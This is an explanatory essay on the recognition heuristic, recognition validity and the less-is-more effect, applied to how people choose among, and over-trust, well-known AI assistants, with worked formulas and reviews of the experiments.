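# The recognition heuristic and trust in well-known AI assistants

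## The recognition heuristic and over-trust: what the two terms mean

The recognition heuristic is a rule of thumb for comparing two things when a person has heard of only one of them. The person assumes that the one they know scores higher. Suppose a woman who works partly from home wants to know whether she can deduct the cost of a desk from her taxes. She could ask either of two AI assistants, but she has heard of only one, ChatGPT. She opens ChatGPT, reads that the desk is deductible, and enters it on her return.

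She picked one assistant over another and then, separately, believed an answer. The recognition heuristic is a theory of how people make the first kind of decision. Over-trust, which means believing a system is more reliable than it is, concerns the second. Psychologists developed the heuristic using questions about city populations, and engineers developed the idea of over-trust for autopilots and factory controllers, so both ideas need some care when applied to a chatbot.

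### The rule and the San Diego question

The psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave the standard statement of the recognition heuristic in *Models of Ecological Rationality* in 2002. The rule is that a person who recognises only one of two objects should conclude that the recognised one "has the higher value with respect to the criterion". The criterion is whatever the person wants to judge but has no direct access to, such as the population of a city, the endowment of a university or, in the tax case, how often an assistant's answers are correct.

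Goldstein and Gigerenzer open with an example in which they asked about a dozen Americans and Germans which city has the larger population, San Diego or San Antonio. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew far less about American cities. All of them had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. For that half, the rule gives the right answer. The Americans had heard of both cities, so they could not use the rule and had to rely on whatever else they knew.

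A dozen people is a very small group. Recognition also cannot fully explain even the Germans' answers, since about half of them knew both names and still chose San Diego. The right answer has since changed. The 2020 US census counted more people in San Antonio than in San Diego, so a German who has heard only of San Diego and applies the same rule would now get the question wrong.

The striking thing about the rule is how little information goes into it. Once a person notices that she knows one name and not the other, she stops. She searches her memory for nothing more about the known option, and no other clue can reverse the choice. Psychologists call a rule of this kind non-compensatory. If the woman with the desk remembered a friend's complaint that ChatGPT is out of date, the complaint would count for nothing. (Psychologists still argue over whether people really ignore that much.)

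Some choices that look like the recognition heuristic fall outside it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, restrict the rule to inferences from memory, so it does not cover a shopper who reads the features of an unfamiliar product off its box. They also exclude cases where a person already knows the answer. People recognise the name of the financier Bernard Madoff, but nobody infers from this that he was a reputable money manager, because they already know he was not.

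Both limits apply to AI assistants. Someone who compares two assistants' test scores on a web page, or tries the same question on both, is not using the recognition heuristic, whichever she chooses. Someone who opens ChatGPT because it is already on her phone is not using the heuristic either, because she has chosen without inferring anything about accuracy.

Findings about cities may also not carry over to chatbots. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* objects that it is hard to know how the city-size experiments generalise to new and messier situations. A city's population is a single number that a census can measure, but an assistant's accuracy depends on what people ask it. An assistant that does well on tax may do badly on medicine, so comparing two assistants' accuracy requires specifying the kind of question.

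### Three levels of knowledge

Goldstein and Gigerenzer distinguish three levels of knowledge that a person may have of an object:

- **Unrecognised:** she has never come across it before.
- **Merely recognised:** she knows that she has come across it, and knows nothing else. Scots have a verb for the social version of this, to *tartle*, which means to recognise a face and remember nothing more about its owner.
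- **Recognised with further knowledge:** she can also say where she met the name, what it belongs to, or what it is good for.

The recognition heuristic depends only on whether a person has come across a name before. A name she merely recognises counts as much as one she knows a lot about.

This makes the tax case harder to interpret. Someone who has heard of ChatGPT has usually heard something about it too, perhaps that students write essays with it or that a colleague recommends it. When she picks it over an unknown rival, she could be using the recognition heuristic or could equally be judging from the other things she knows. We can't tell which from her choice alone.

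Recognition also depends on what a person thinks the question is about. In their review *The recognition heuristic*, Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011) give the example of a German who has heard of Paris in France but not of Paris, Tennessee. In a test on American cities, she may rightly treat "Paris" as a name she does not know. Similarly, many people know Gemini as a sign of the zodiac and Claude as a French first name but have not heard of either as an AI assistant.

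### Familiarity, availability, fluency and reputation

Everyday speech runs recognition together with several neighbouring ideas, and the differences decide which theory a piece of evidence supports.

Familiarity with a product comes in degrees, depending on how much a person knows about it or how often she has used it. In the recognition heuristic, recognition is yes or no, so a name she has met ten times and a name she has met sixty times both count as recognised. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accept that this is a simplification, but think it a reasonable one. A daily user of ChatGPT who prefers it to an assistant she has tried twice is not using the recognition heuristic, because she recognises both.

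Memory researchers use "familiarity" differently. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* gives George Mandler's example of someone who meets the town butcher on a bus and feels sure of knowing him but can't remember from where. That feeling is close to what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call mere recognition.

The availability heuristic depends on recall. A person who uses it judges by how quickly examples come to mind or how many do, as when she decides that an assistant is accurate because she can easily think of times it was right. Recall is harder than recognition, and people recognise far more names than they can produce unprompted. The survey question "Which AI assistants can you name?" tests recall. Showing people a list and asking "Which of these have you heard of?" tests recognition, and the share of respondents who say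 they have heard of a name is its *awareness*.

Fluency is ease of processing, and it applies to both names and text. With names, it supplies a rule for cases that the recognition heuristic does not cover. If a person has heard of both options but recognises one faster, the *fluency heuristic* is to infer that the faster one scores higher. Someone who has heard of both ChatGPT and Claude cannot choose between them by recognition, but she might choose ChatGPT by fluency if she recognises that name more quickly. With text, fluency is how easy an answer is to read. An obscure assistant can write as smoothly as a famous one, so fluent text can affect belief whichever assistant wrote it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that users may mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

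Reputation here means a belief about quality, though management researchers often use the word more broadly. In work on American business schools, Rindova, Williamson and Petkova split an organisation's reputation into its perceived ability to produce good quality and its prominence in people's minds. Prominence is close to recognition, but perceived quality is different, since many people recognise Madoff's name without thinking well of him. A person relies on reputation if she picks ChatGPT because she has heard that it is accurate, and on recognition if she picks it only because she has heard of it.

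Popularity is another separate clue. Pachur and colleagues distinguish an individual's own recognition from *collective recognition*, the share of a population that knows a name. "Everyone uses it, so it must be good" is an inference from what other people know or do, while the recognition heuristic starts from one person's memory. Survey figures on awareness describe populations, so they cannot show by themselves that anyone used the heuristic.

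### Trust, reliance and too much of either

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on.

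Lee and See define over-trust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. An attitude is harder to compare with an error rate than the belief behind it, so over-trust is most usefully measured as a belief. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the woman with the desk expects ChatGPT to get 95 of every 100 tax questions right, and it gets 80 right. Her over-trust is the difference, 15 percentage points. If she expected 80, her trust would be well *calibrated*, in Lee and See's term, and if she expected 60, she would be trusting too little.

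Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as adopting a wrong output, or handing a task to a system when one should not. If she acts on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and catches the other 8, she has over-relied 12 times.

Over-trust and over-reliance often go together, but either can occur alone. She might expect 95 correct answers but still check every one with the tax office because a penalty would be costly, which is over-trust without over-reliance. Or she might know that the figure is 80 and still copy out a wrong answer because her return is due in an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, and neither requires overestimating it. So a famous name could raise people's trust without changing their behaviour, and people could rely heavily on an assistant for reasons unrelated to its name.

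*The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses "underreliance" for the opposite error, rejecting correct output, and treats it as potentially just as harmful. A taxpayer who rejects a correct answer because she has never heard of the assistant may pay tax she does not owe.

Measuring any of this takes more than counting how often people agree with a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that agreement alone does not show whether a person followed good advice, followed bad advice, or had already reached the same view. Chat logs are also limited, because they record what a user typed next but, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reveal little about her private beliefs and later decisions.

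### The company, the assistant and the model

Trust also needs an object. Lee and See observe that people can trust an institution, a whole automated system or one mode of it, and that trust at one level does not reliably go with trust at another. With AI, there are at least three possible objects of trust: the company, the assistant and the underlying model. OpenAI is a company, and ChatGPT is its assistant, the product people type into. The model is the trained system that produces the answers, and OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google uses the name Gemini for both its assistant and its models, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

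Most people recognise an assistant by name, but the assistant's accuracy depends mainly on its model and on the search tools and settings the company adds. A company can replace the model and keep the name, so a user's good experience last year may have been with a different system. Assistants with different names can also share a model. Microsoft, for example, built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. If a famous assistant and an obscure one run on the same model with similar tools, they may be almost equally accurate.

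### Two questions about a known name

Whether a known name leads people to the better assistant depends on how often the known option is the better one, a proportion that psychologists call recognition validity. Over-trust is a separate matter, because the heuristic only ranks the assistants and doesn't estimate how good the chosen one is. In the invented example, ChatGPT gets 80 tax questions in 100 right. If the unknown assistant gets 70 right, the woman's rule has picked the better assistant, but she still over-trusts it by 15 points. If the unknown assistant gets 85 right and she correctly expects 80 from ChatGPT, the rule has picked the worse assistant, but she doesn't over-trust it.

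A known name isn't enough to justify believing a given answer. Even a perfectly calibrated 80 is an average over many tax questions, some easy and some hard. ChatGPT might be almost always right about a filing deadline and wrong half the time about home-office furniture, where the rules can differ between employees and the self-employed. She sees the same name in both cases, so she can't use it to work out which kind of question she has asked. To justify entering the desk on her return, she needs evidence about the desk, such as a passage in the tax authority's guidance that covers her situation.

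## When recognising a name gives the right answer: the formula

A person who picks the only name she has heard of will usually be right if better options tend to become better known, and usually wrong if worse ones do. For a given set of names, psychologists can measure how often the recognised option is the better one, and a short formula uses that measurement to calculate an expected score on a test.

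### How a hidden quantity makes a name known

Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain the connection using the example of university endowments, the money that universities hold as investments. Endowments are often confidential, so someone who wonders which of two universities is richer may be unable to look it up. But newspapers tend to mention rich universities more often, and readers are more likely to have come across names that appear often. The newspaper is a *mediator* because its coverage reflects the criterion, endowment size, without revealing it, and also makes names known. A reader who has heard of only one of the two universities can therefore infer that it is probably the richer one.

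Three measures describe this chain. The *ecological correlation* is between the criterion (here, endowments) and the mediator (newspaper mentions). The *surrogate correlation* is between the mediator and recognition. *Recognition validity* measures how well recognition predicts the criterion.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer measured all three correlations for cities. They counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles from 1985 to 1997 that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, population correlated .70 with mentions, mentions correlated .79 with recognition, and recognition correlated .60 with population. For American cities, using mentions in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and recognition by 30 students in Salzburg, the figures were .72,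 .86 and .66.

In both countries, recognition correlated more strongly with newspaper coverage than with population. Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large cities, but they got little coverage in Chicago and their recognition rates were low.

We can roughly check the chain by assuming that population affects recognition only through press coverage and that the relations are linear. The correlation between population and recognition should then be about .70 times .79, or .55, which is close to the measured .60. This doesn't show that Chicagoans learned the names from the *Tribune* itself, since television and schoolbooks probably mention the same cities most often.

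### Counting right and wrong pairs

Psychologists usually express recognition validity as a share of pairs and write it α. To calculate it, take every pair in which a person recognises exactly one option. Let R be the number of these pairs in which the recognised option really is higher on the criterion, and W the number in which it is lower. Then:

α = R / (R + W)

Suppose five AI assistants are ranked by their accuracy on tax questions, from A (the most accurate) to E (the least). The woman with the desk has heard of A, B and D, so six pairs contain one assistant she knows and one she doesn't. The one she knows is more accurate in every pair except D against C, so her α is 5/6, or about .83. A neighbour who has heard only of C and E also has six such pairs, but the known assistant is more accurate only in C against D. The neighbour's α is therefore 1/6, although the assistants and the rule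 are the same.

α also depends on the question. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a study of Swiss cities in which α was .86 for judging population but .51, barely better than a coin toss, for judging distance from the centre of Switzerland. And it depends on the reference class, the set of options from which the pairs come. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer surveyed 20 Berliners, average α was .95 for the populations of the ten largest Indian cities, .68 for the size of the ten largest American banks and .64 for the size of the ten largest seas. At .68, someone who always picked the bank she had heard of would be wrong about one time in three.

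The share of pairs and the correlation measure much the same thing. In *Recognition-based inference*, Pachur (2010) derives a conversion that, under simplifying assumptions, adds 1 to the rank correlation between recognition and the criterion and halves the result. If the Chicago figure of .60 is treated as a rank correlation, this gives an α of .80, about the value Goldstein and Gigerenzer report for individual University of Chicago students judging German cities.

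### The accuracy formula

A test that covers every possible pair also includes pairs in which the person recognises both names and pairs in which she recognises neither, so α alone can't predict her score. Call the number of options in the reference class N and the number she recognises n. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs in all, of three kinds:

- **One recognised:** each of the n known options can meet each of the N−n unknown ones, which makes n(N−n) pairs. She follows the recognition heuristic and gets a share α of them right.
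- **Neither recognised:** there are (N−n)(N−n−1)/2 of these. She guesses and gets half right.
- **Both recognised:** there are n(n−1)/2 of these. She has to use whatever else she knows, and the share she gets right is her *knowledge validity*, β.

Multiplying each count by its accuracy gives the expected number of correct answers for that kind of pair. Adding the three results and dividing by the total number of pairs gives the expected share of correct answers, f(n):

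f(n) = [α × n(N−n) + ½ × (N−n)(N−n−1)/2 + β × n(n−1)/2] ÷ [N(N−1)/2]

With five assistants, three of them known, six pairs have one known name, one has none and three have two. If the woman gets two of the three pairs with two known names right, her β is 2/3, and she can expect 5 + 0.5 + 2 = 7.5 correct answers out of 10.

### Three sisters and a geography test

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, choosing the more populous of two cities in each question. The youngest has never heard of any German city. The eldest has studied hard and heard of all 100. The middle sister knows the names of 50 from conversations she overheard at her parents' cocktail parties. These tend to be the larger cities, so her α is .8. When the middle or eldest sister recognises both cities, she uses her other knowledge and is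 right 60% of the time, so β is .6 for both.

The youngest can only guess, and scores 50%. The eldest recognises both cities in every pair, so she scores 60%. For the middle sister, the expected number of correct answers across all 4,950 possible pairs is:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Correct if α = .8 | Correct if α = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city recognised | 2,500 | 2,000 | 750 |
| Neither recognised | 1,225 | 612.5 | 612.5 |
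| Both recognised | 1,225 | 735 | 735 |
| **All pairs** | **4,950** | **3,347.5 (68%)** | **2,097.5 (42%)** |

With an α of .8 she beats her elder sister by almost 8 percentage points, although she has heard of half as many cities.

The last column changes only α, which drops to .3. In this case, the guests at the cocktail parties talked mostly about spa towns, so the 50 names she picked up belong mainly to the smaller cities on the list. She follows the same rule as before, but her score falls to 42%, which is worse than that of the youngest, who knows nothing. She would have got about 52% if she had tossed a coin whenever she recognised only one of the names.

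So how well the rule works depends on how names become known in the place where a person uses it. Psychologists call this fit between a rule and its surroundings *ecological rationality*.

### Why recognising fewer names can help

The middle sister's win is an example of the *less-is-more effect*, in which people who recognise only some of the options judge more accurately than people who recognise all of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer use calculus to prove that the effect occurs whenever α is greater than β and both stay constant as n changes. One can reach the same conclusion by imagining that the eldest sister starts to forget names.

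When she forgets one city, she recognises only one name instead of both in each of the 99 pairs containing it. Her accuracy on those pairs rises from .6 to .8, so she can expect about 20 more correct answers, and her score goes from 60% to 60.4%. If α and β had been equal, forgetting the city would have made no difference, and if α had been smaller than β, it would have lowered her score.

Forgetting a second city improves another 98 pairs in the same way. But she now recognises neither name in one pair, the two forgotten cities, so she has to guess and her accuracy on that pair drops from .8 to .5. The more cities she forgets, the more such pairs there are. Her score peaks at 68.1% when she still recognises 60 cities, where the gains and losses from forgetting another city balance.

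Real people's α and β don't stay constant. If the woman with the desk now hears of either C or E, she will recognise four names, but her α will depend on which one she hears of. With C, she will know every assistant except the worst one, and her α will rise from .83 to 1. With E, it will fall to .5.

Smithson (2010) shows in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic* that once α and β can vary, an α greater than β is neither necessary nor sufficient for the less-is-more effect. In one example, a person recognises six items out of ten, with an α of .71 and a β of .93. She scores 76%, but would score only 67% if she recognised all ten. The clue she relies on when she knows both names works very well among her six items but much less well across the whole set, so her β would fall if she learned the other four. In another example, α is greater than β (.67 against .60), yet the person scores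 62% when recognising six items and would score 78% when recognising all ten.

### The simulation with 83 German cities

Goldstein and Gigerenzer knew that holding α constant was a simplification, and ran a computer simulation in which it could change with each new name learned. They ranked the 83 German cities by how many of 67 Chicago students had heard of them, and gave the names to a program in that order, as a rough model of how an American might come to know them. Munich came first and Berlin second. After each new name, they tested the program on every pair of cities.

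When the program could use only name recognition, its accuracy started at chance, rose, and fell back to chance once it recognised all 83 names. At that point it had to guess, because it recognised every name and knew nothing else.

In other runs the program also received facts about each city it recognised. One was whether the city had hosted an exposition. When only one city in a pair had, it was the larger one 91% of the time. Even with this fact, accuracy fell once the program recognised more than 58 cities. With a second fact, whether the city had a major-league football team, the program was less accurate when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised 23. With nine facts per city, probably more than any German knows, the accuracy curve was nearly flat, but its final point, with all 83 cities recognised, was still lower than 24 earlier points.

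The effect therefore doesn't require a constant α, at least for these cities. The simulation is less informative about people, because the program received a city's name and every available fact about it together. Someone who has heard of 80 German cities has probably spent more time on German geography than someone who has heard of 20, and may be better at comparing any two cities they both know.

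### How often the effect appears in people

The early evidence from people was thin. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 University of Chicago students on the 22 largest cities in the United States and in Germany. The students recognised only about half of the German cities, and many thought Bonn, then the 23rd largest, was the largest. They still averaged 71.4% correct on German cities and 71.1% on American ones. Their doing no worse on German cities is surprising, but the 0.3-point gap is negligible, and one country's cities may be easier to rank than the other's.

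In another experiment, 16 Munich residents saw the same American city names repeatedly in weekly sessions over four weeks. Names that had been new to them began to feel familiar, and they became more likely to choose those cities over ones they had known from the start. Their accuracy on a set of repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. All of these questions used pairs in which the participant had originally known exactly one name, and recognising the second name reduces accuracy most in those pairs. The drop therefore supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that accuracy fell across all pairs.

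In 2009 the BBC asked its radio audience whether Detroit or Milwaukee has the larger population. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that 82% of the listeners in London correctly said Detroit, compared with 65% in New York. They call this an informal replication. Because it used only one pair of cities, it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

Pachur gathered ten data sets, on subjects from hockey players to company profits. Average α was greater than average β in all ten, but only some showed signs of the effect. In one, people forecast the results of matches in the 2004 European football championship. Average α was .71 and average β was .60, yet accuracy rose steadily with the number of teams a person had heard of.

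The results are mixed partly because the predicted effect is often tiny. With an α of .8 and a β of .7, recognising the ideal number of names beats recognising all of them by only 2.6 percentage points. If one person answers 100 questions, luck alone can easily move her score by more than that.

Pachur's other explanation is that β tends to rise with n. In nine of the ten data sets, people who recognised more names were also better at judging between two names they knew. This works against the effect, because the person who recognises everything also has more knowledge to use. For the hockey data, Pachur simulated every combination of a lower and a higher level of recognition. The lower level gave the better score in 2.4% of the combinations when α and β were unrelated to n, and in 0.2% when they had the correlations found in the real data.

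*Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* (Lee, 2015) reports the most direct test. Lee asked 225 students in California to compare cities in Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States and to mark which ones they recognised. When students recognised only one city and chose it, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% when they recognised both. The 74% excludes pairs in which they chose the unrecognised city, so it isn't exactly α. Recognition was the more accurate guide for 96% of the students, so conditions seem ideal for a less-is-more effect.

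But students who recognised a moderate number of cities did not outscore those who recognised nearly all. If anything, accuracy rose slightly with recognition, and the data favoured a straight line over the predicted hump-shaped curve by at least 15 to 1.

Lee traces this to changes in the accuracy of recognition itself. Choices that followed recognition were right about 90% of the time among students who knew very few or nearly all of a country's cities, but only 60 to 70% of the time among those who knew around half. A likely explanation is that someone who knows three Italian cities probably knows the biggest, and someone who has missed only three has probably missed small ones, while a person who knows half of them is more likely to know some smaller cities and miss some larger ones. The rule was least accurate for the people who could use it most often. Most of the students with very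 high recognition were judging American cities, so differences between countries may play some part, although Lee found no drop at high recognition within the American data either.

The less-is-more effect is mathematically sound but seldom shows up clearly in people. People who don't show it may still use recognition, since Lee's students chose the known city about ten times as often as the unknown one. The effect also doesn't prove that people follow the recognition heuristic. In *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic*, Beaman, Smith and colleagues (2010) show that it can arise when people choose in other ways.

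### What follows for a choice between assistants

The heuristic gives no answer when a person recognises both names, however high α is. If she recognises every option, n equals N, the first two terms of the formula are zero, and her score is β. The middle sister recognises half of the cities, which gives her the most chances to use the heuristic, but even she can apply it to only about half of the pairs.

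When α is below one half, the heuristic does worse than a coin toss, and the person using it may be unable to tell, because a name feels just as familiar whether it became known for good reasons or bad ones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore require α to be well above .5 before anyone relies on the rule. They add that the pair should be a fair sample from its reference class. When they put the Detroit question to audiences outside the United States, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they suspected a trick. They were wrong, but their suspicion was reasonable, because a rule that works well on average can fail on a pair picked for its surprising answer. An advertisement uses such a pair when it compares a famous assistant with an obscure one because the obscure one won.

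The heuristic also only ranks assistants, as the tax example showed. A high α doesn't change that, because R and W depend only on which member of each pair is better. Suppose that assistants A to E answer 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 of every 100 tax questions correctly. The woman who has heard of A, B and D has an α of 5/6. If each assistant answered 40 fewer questions correctly, their order would be the same, so her α would still be 5/6. The heuristic would still lead her to choose A over C, and A, though the best of the five, would get 45 of every 100 questions wrong.

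## Do people judge by recognition alone?

The accuracy formula assumes that a person who has heard of only one of two options always chooses it. Early experiments found that people nearly always do. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether recognition is the reason.

### Choosing the known city

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 22 University of Chicago students which of two German cities had more inhabitants. Six students judged every pair of the 25 largest cities (300 questions), and the other sixteen judged every pair of the 30 largest (435 questions). The students also ticked the cities they had heard of on a list. The researchers could then take the pairs in which a student recognized only one city and calculate the share in which she chose that city, which psychologists call the *accordance rate*.

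One student recognized only one of the two cities in 156 pairs and chose that city as the larger every time. Another did so in 216 of 221 such pairs. Across the group, students chose the recognized city between 73% and 100% of the time, with a mean of 90%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer argued that students who weighed up everything they knew would have chosen the unrecognized city more often, since people hear of cities for many reasons unrelated to size.

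Another experiment gave 21 students a reason to go against the recognition heuristic. The students learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a football team in the top league, and that a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 78% of pairs. Each student also learned the names of eight well-known cities, four with a team and four without. The students kept their notes during the test, and anyone who got more than 80% right had a chance of winning $15.

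Only 16 of the 66 pairs in the test counted toward the result. In each of these, the student had never heard of one city, and she knew the other but had just learned that it had no team. Goldstein and Gigerenzer dropped the pairs where they had misjudged which names a student knew, which left 296 choices. The students chose the city they knew in 273 of these (92%), and 12 of the 21 students did so every time.

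This is weaker evidence than it looks that the students ignored the football teams, because the football facts only slightly favoured the unknown city. The students could place four of the nine teams, which left five among the 22 cities they had learned nothing about. An unknown city therefore had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. If it had one, the chance that it was larger than the city they knew was 78%. If it had none, the football facts were no help and the chance was 50%. On the football facts alone, the overall chance that the unknown city was larger was (5/22 × .78) + (17/22 × .5), or about 56%. A student who believed that recognition is right 80% of the time could have taken the football into account and still chosen the city she knew.

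### Ignoring other knowledge or outweighing it

The recognition heuristic is non-compensatory, meaning that other *cues* cannot outweigh recognition. (A cue is a fact, such as having a football team, that tends to go with the criterion but doesn't determine it.) Gigerenzer and Goldstein illustrate this with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, each of which is larger than the sum of those after it. If recognition has a weight of 1 and four other cues have the remaining weights, those four add up to only 15/16, so recognition decides the matter even when all of them point the other way.

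A student who picks the city she recognizes could reach that choice in several ways. She might stop searching her memory once she notices that she recognizes only one of the names, as Goldstein and Gigerenzer originally proposed. She might remember that the city has no football team but ignore it when deciding. Or she might weigh everything she remembers and find that recognition outweighs the rest. She picks the same city in all three cases, so we can't tell from her choice which of these happened.

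### Why a matching choice proves little

Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, argues that researchers have confused choosing the recognised option with using the recognition heuristic. The two are easy to confuse because recognised options usually have other points in their favour. An American who has heard of Munich but not Bielefeld may also know that Munich has a big airport and a famous beer festival, either of which suggests a large city. If she picked Munich as the larger city because of its airport, her answer would still match the heuristic's prediction.

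Guessing also inflates the accordance rate. Pohl gives the example of a person who chooses the known option 70% of the time. If the other 30% of her choices were guesses, about another 30% must have been guesses that happened to favor the known option, so recognition might explain only 40% of her choices. The same correction lowers the Chicago students' rate from 90% to 80%. So guessing can't account for their results, but other knowledge might.

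To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which recognition points one way and other knowledge points the other.

### When recognition and knowledge conflict

Daniel Oppenheimer asked Stanford students to compare the sizes of small nearby towns, such as Sausalito, and foreign cities he had made up, such as Heingjing and Las Besas. According to the review by Pachur and colleagues, the students chose the town they knew in only 37% of cases. In another experiment, the known places were famous for something other than size, such as Chernobyl for its nuclear disaster, and only about 30% of participants chose them.

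Defenders of the heuristic reply that these tests were unfair. The students probably knew that Sausalito is tiny, so they could have worked out the answer without relying on any cue. Heingjing doesn't exist, so it has no population, and nobody can calculate a recognition validity for a set that includes it.

Pohl points out that Goldstein and Gigerenzer themselves considered objects that people recognise *because* they score low, and wrote that the heuristic still predicts people will choose them. Oppenheimer tested that prediction. In a joint 2011 editorial, Pohl, Vitouch and Marewski, who disagree about the heuristic, acknowledge that it may have looked to critics like a "moving target".

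Forecasts avoid part of the problem, because nobody can know the result in advance. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe a study in which 50 Turkish students predicted the winners of English FA Cup matches. When one team was completely unfamiliar to a student and the other at least slightly familiar, the student picked the more familiar team in 627 of 662 cases (95%). But many English teams are named after their city, so the students may still have known that the familiar team came from a big one.

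To control what else people knew, Ben Newell and David Shanks invented company names, made some of them familiar by repeating them, and asked participants which to invest in. When the familiar company was the better investment 80% of the time, participants chose it 88% of the time, and when it was better 65% of the time, they chose it 62% of the time. Participants could also pay for more information, and often did. Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that people have no reason to treat a name they know only from the laboratory like one they have met in ordinary life.

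Newell and Duncan Fernandez again used real cities and football teams. Participants chose the known city 98% of the time after learning that it had a team and 64% after learning that it had none. They also chose it less often when they thought the unknown city was likely to have a team (77%, compared with 86%). If people used only recognition, what they knew or believed about the teams should not have affected their choices.

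Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth used a cue that predicted the population of American cities better than recognition did. Having an international airport correlated .71 with population, while recognition correlated .56. Their German participants picked the recognized city as larger in 95% of pairs when they did not know whether it had an international airport, and in 82% when they had learned that it did not. Richter and Späth concluded that people treat recognition as one cue among several.

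Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked for the individual results and found that the 82% average matched few participants. Even after learning that the known city had no airport, 17 of the 28 participants chose it in at least 31 of 32 pairs. Most of the drop came from a minority who changed many of their answers. Newell and Fernandez's averages also combine people who responded differently, since 23% of their participants chose the known city every time.

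Thorsten Pachur, Arndt Bröder and Julian Marewski then gave participants three cues at once that contradicted recognition, and about half still always chose the British city they knew. Most participants had rated several of those cues as better guides than recognition. This makes it harder to argue that the half who always chose the known city had considered all the cues and given recognition more weight. The result isn't conclusive, because the unknown city might also have lacked the features that the known city lacked.

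On average, people choose the known option less often when they learn something that counts against it, as the critics say. But a large group chooses it just as often as before, which is hard to explain with a theory that everyone makes trade-offs.

### A model that separates recognition from other knowledge

Pohl also noticed that people choose a known option more often when they know something about it beyond its name, which should not happen if they judge by recognition alone. In data that Marewski and others collected on large cities, participants chose the known city in 96% of pairs when they had further knowledge of it and in 86% when they had none. For political parties in an election, the figures were 89% and 62%. Defenders answer that recognition is also a less reliable guide when a person knows only the name. For the parties, recognition was right 92% of the time when people had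 further knowledge and 68% when they had none.

Another sign that people use more than recognition is that they choose the known option more often when it is the right answer. Someone who used only recognition couldn't tell when it was right, so she should choose the known option equally often in both cases. In an experiment by Benjamin Hilbig and Pohl, participants chose the known city in 82% of pairs when it was the larger and in 76% when it was the smaller. Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, calls this gap the discrimination index and accepts that it is above zero for most people, even those with high accordance rates.

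A gap of six points shows that people sometimes used other knowledge, but not how often. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010), in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled*, built a measurement model to estimate this. In the model, a person who recognizes only one of two names judges by recognition alone with probability r. Otherwise she uses her other knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability β.

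When she goes by recognition, she picks the known city whether it is larger or not. When she goes by other knowledge, she picks it with probability β if it is larger and 1 − β if it is smaller. This gives two equations:

share choosing the known city when it is larger = r + (1 − r)β

share choosing the known city when it is smaller = r + (1 − r)(1 − β)

The right-hand sides add up to 1 + r, so r is the sum of the two shares minus 1. With Hilbig and Pohl's figures, r = .82 + .76 − 1 = .58. Participants chose the known city in roughly 80% of pairs, but by this calculation they relied on recognition alone in only 58%. The full model also uses pairs where a person knows both names or neither, which helps to estimate β and the effect of guessing.

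Hilbig and colleagues applied the model to several data sets and got estimates of r from .62 to .76. These estimates are compatible with the high accordance rates in the early experiments. For example, if r is .7, and α and β are .8 and .6, as for the middle Parisian sister, a person will choose the known option in 87% of pairs.

The model gives the same result whether people ignore their other knowledge or consider it but let recognition outweigh it. Someone who considers everything she knows but always chooses the known city still gets an r of 1. Pachur's analysis of response times suggests that such people exist. Of 105 participants, 54 had always chosen the known city. The other 51 answered more slowly when they had learned facts that counted against that city. The 54 showed the same pattern more weakly, but they should not have slowed at all if they had never considered those facts.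 An r of .7 therefore means only that other knowledge made no difference to about 70% of the choices, and people may still have considered it.

### Recognising first, then evaluating

Gigerenzer and Goldstein say they never expected people to rely on recognition for every question. In their 2011 account, a person who recognises only one option first judges whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question, a step they call *evaluation*. If she decides it isn't, she uses another strategy.

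In an experiment on infectious diseases by Pachur and Ralph Hertwig, most participants had heard of leprosy and knew that it has nearly died out. When asked whether leprosy or a disease they had never heard of was more common, they chose the unfamiliar disease 85% of the time.

People may also consider how they came to know a name. Pachur suggests that they might find a name a poorer guide if they can trace it to a single source, such as a friend's holiday, than if they have met it in too many places to remember. By that reasoning, a person who knows an AI assistant only from one advertisement should give its name less weight.

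Brain scans provide some evidence that evaluation is a separate step from recognition. Kirsten Volz and colleagues asked people either whether they had heard of Milan or whether Milan was larger than Modena. The comparison produced more activity in a frontal region that earlier studies had linked to evaluative judgements. But a comparison also requires people to consider two cities and choose between them, so the extra activity need not come from evaluating recognition.

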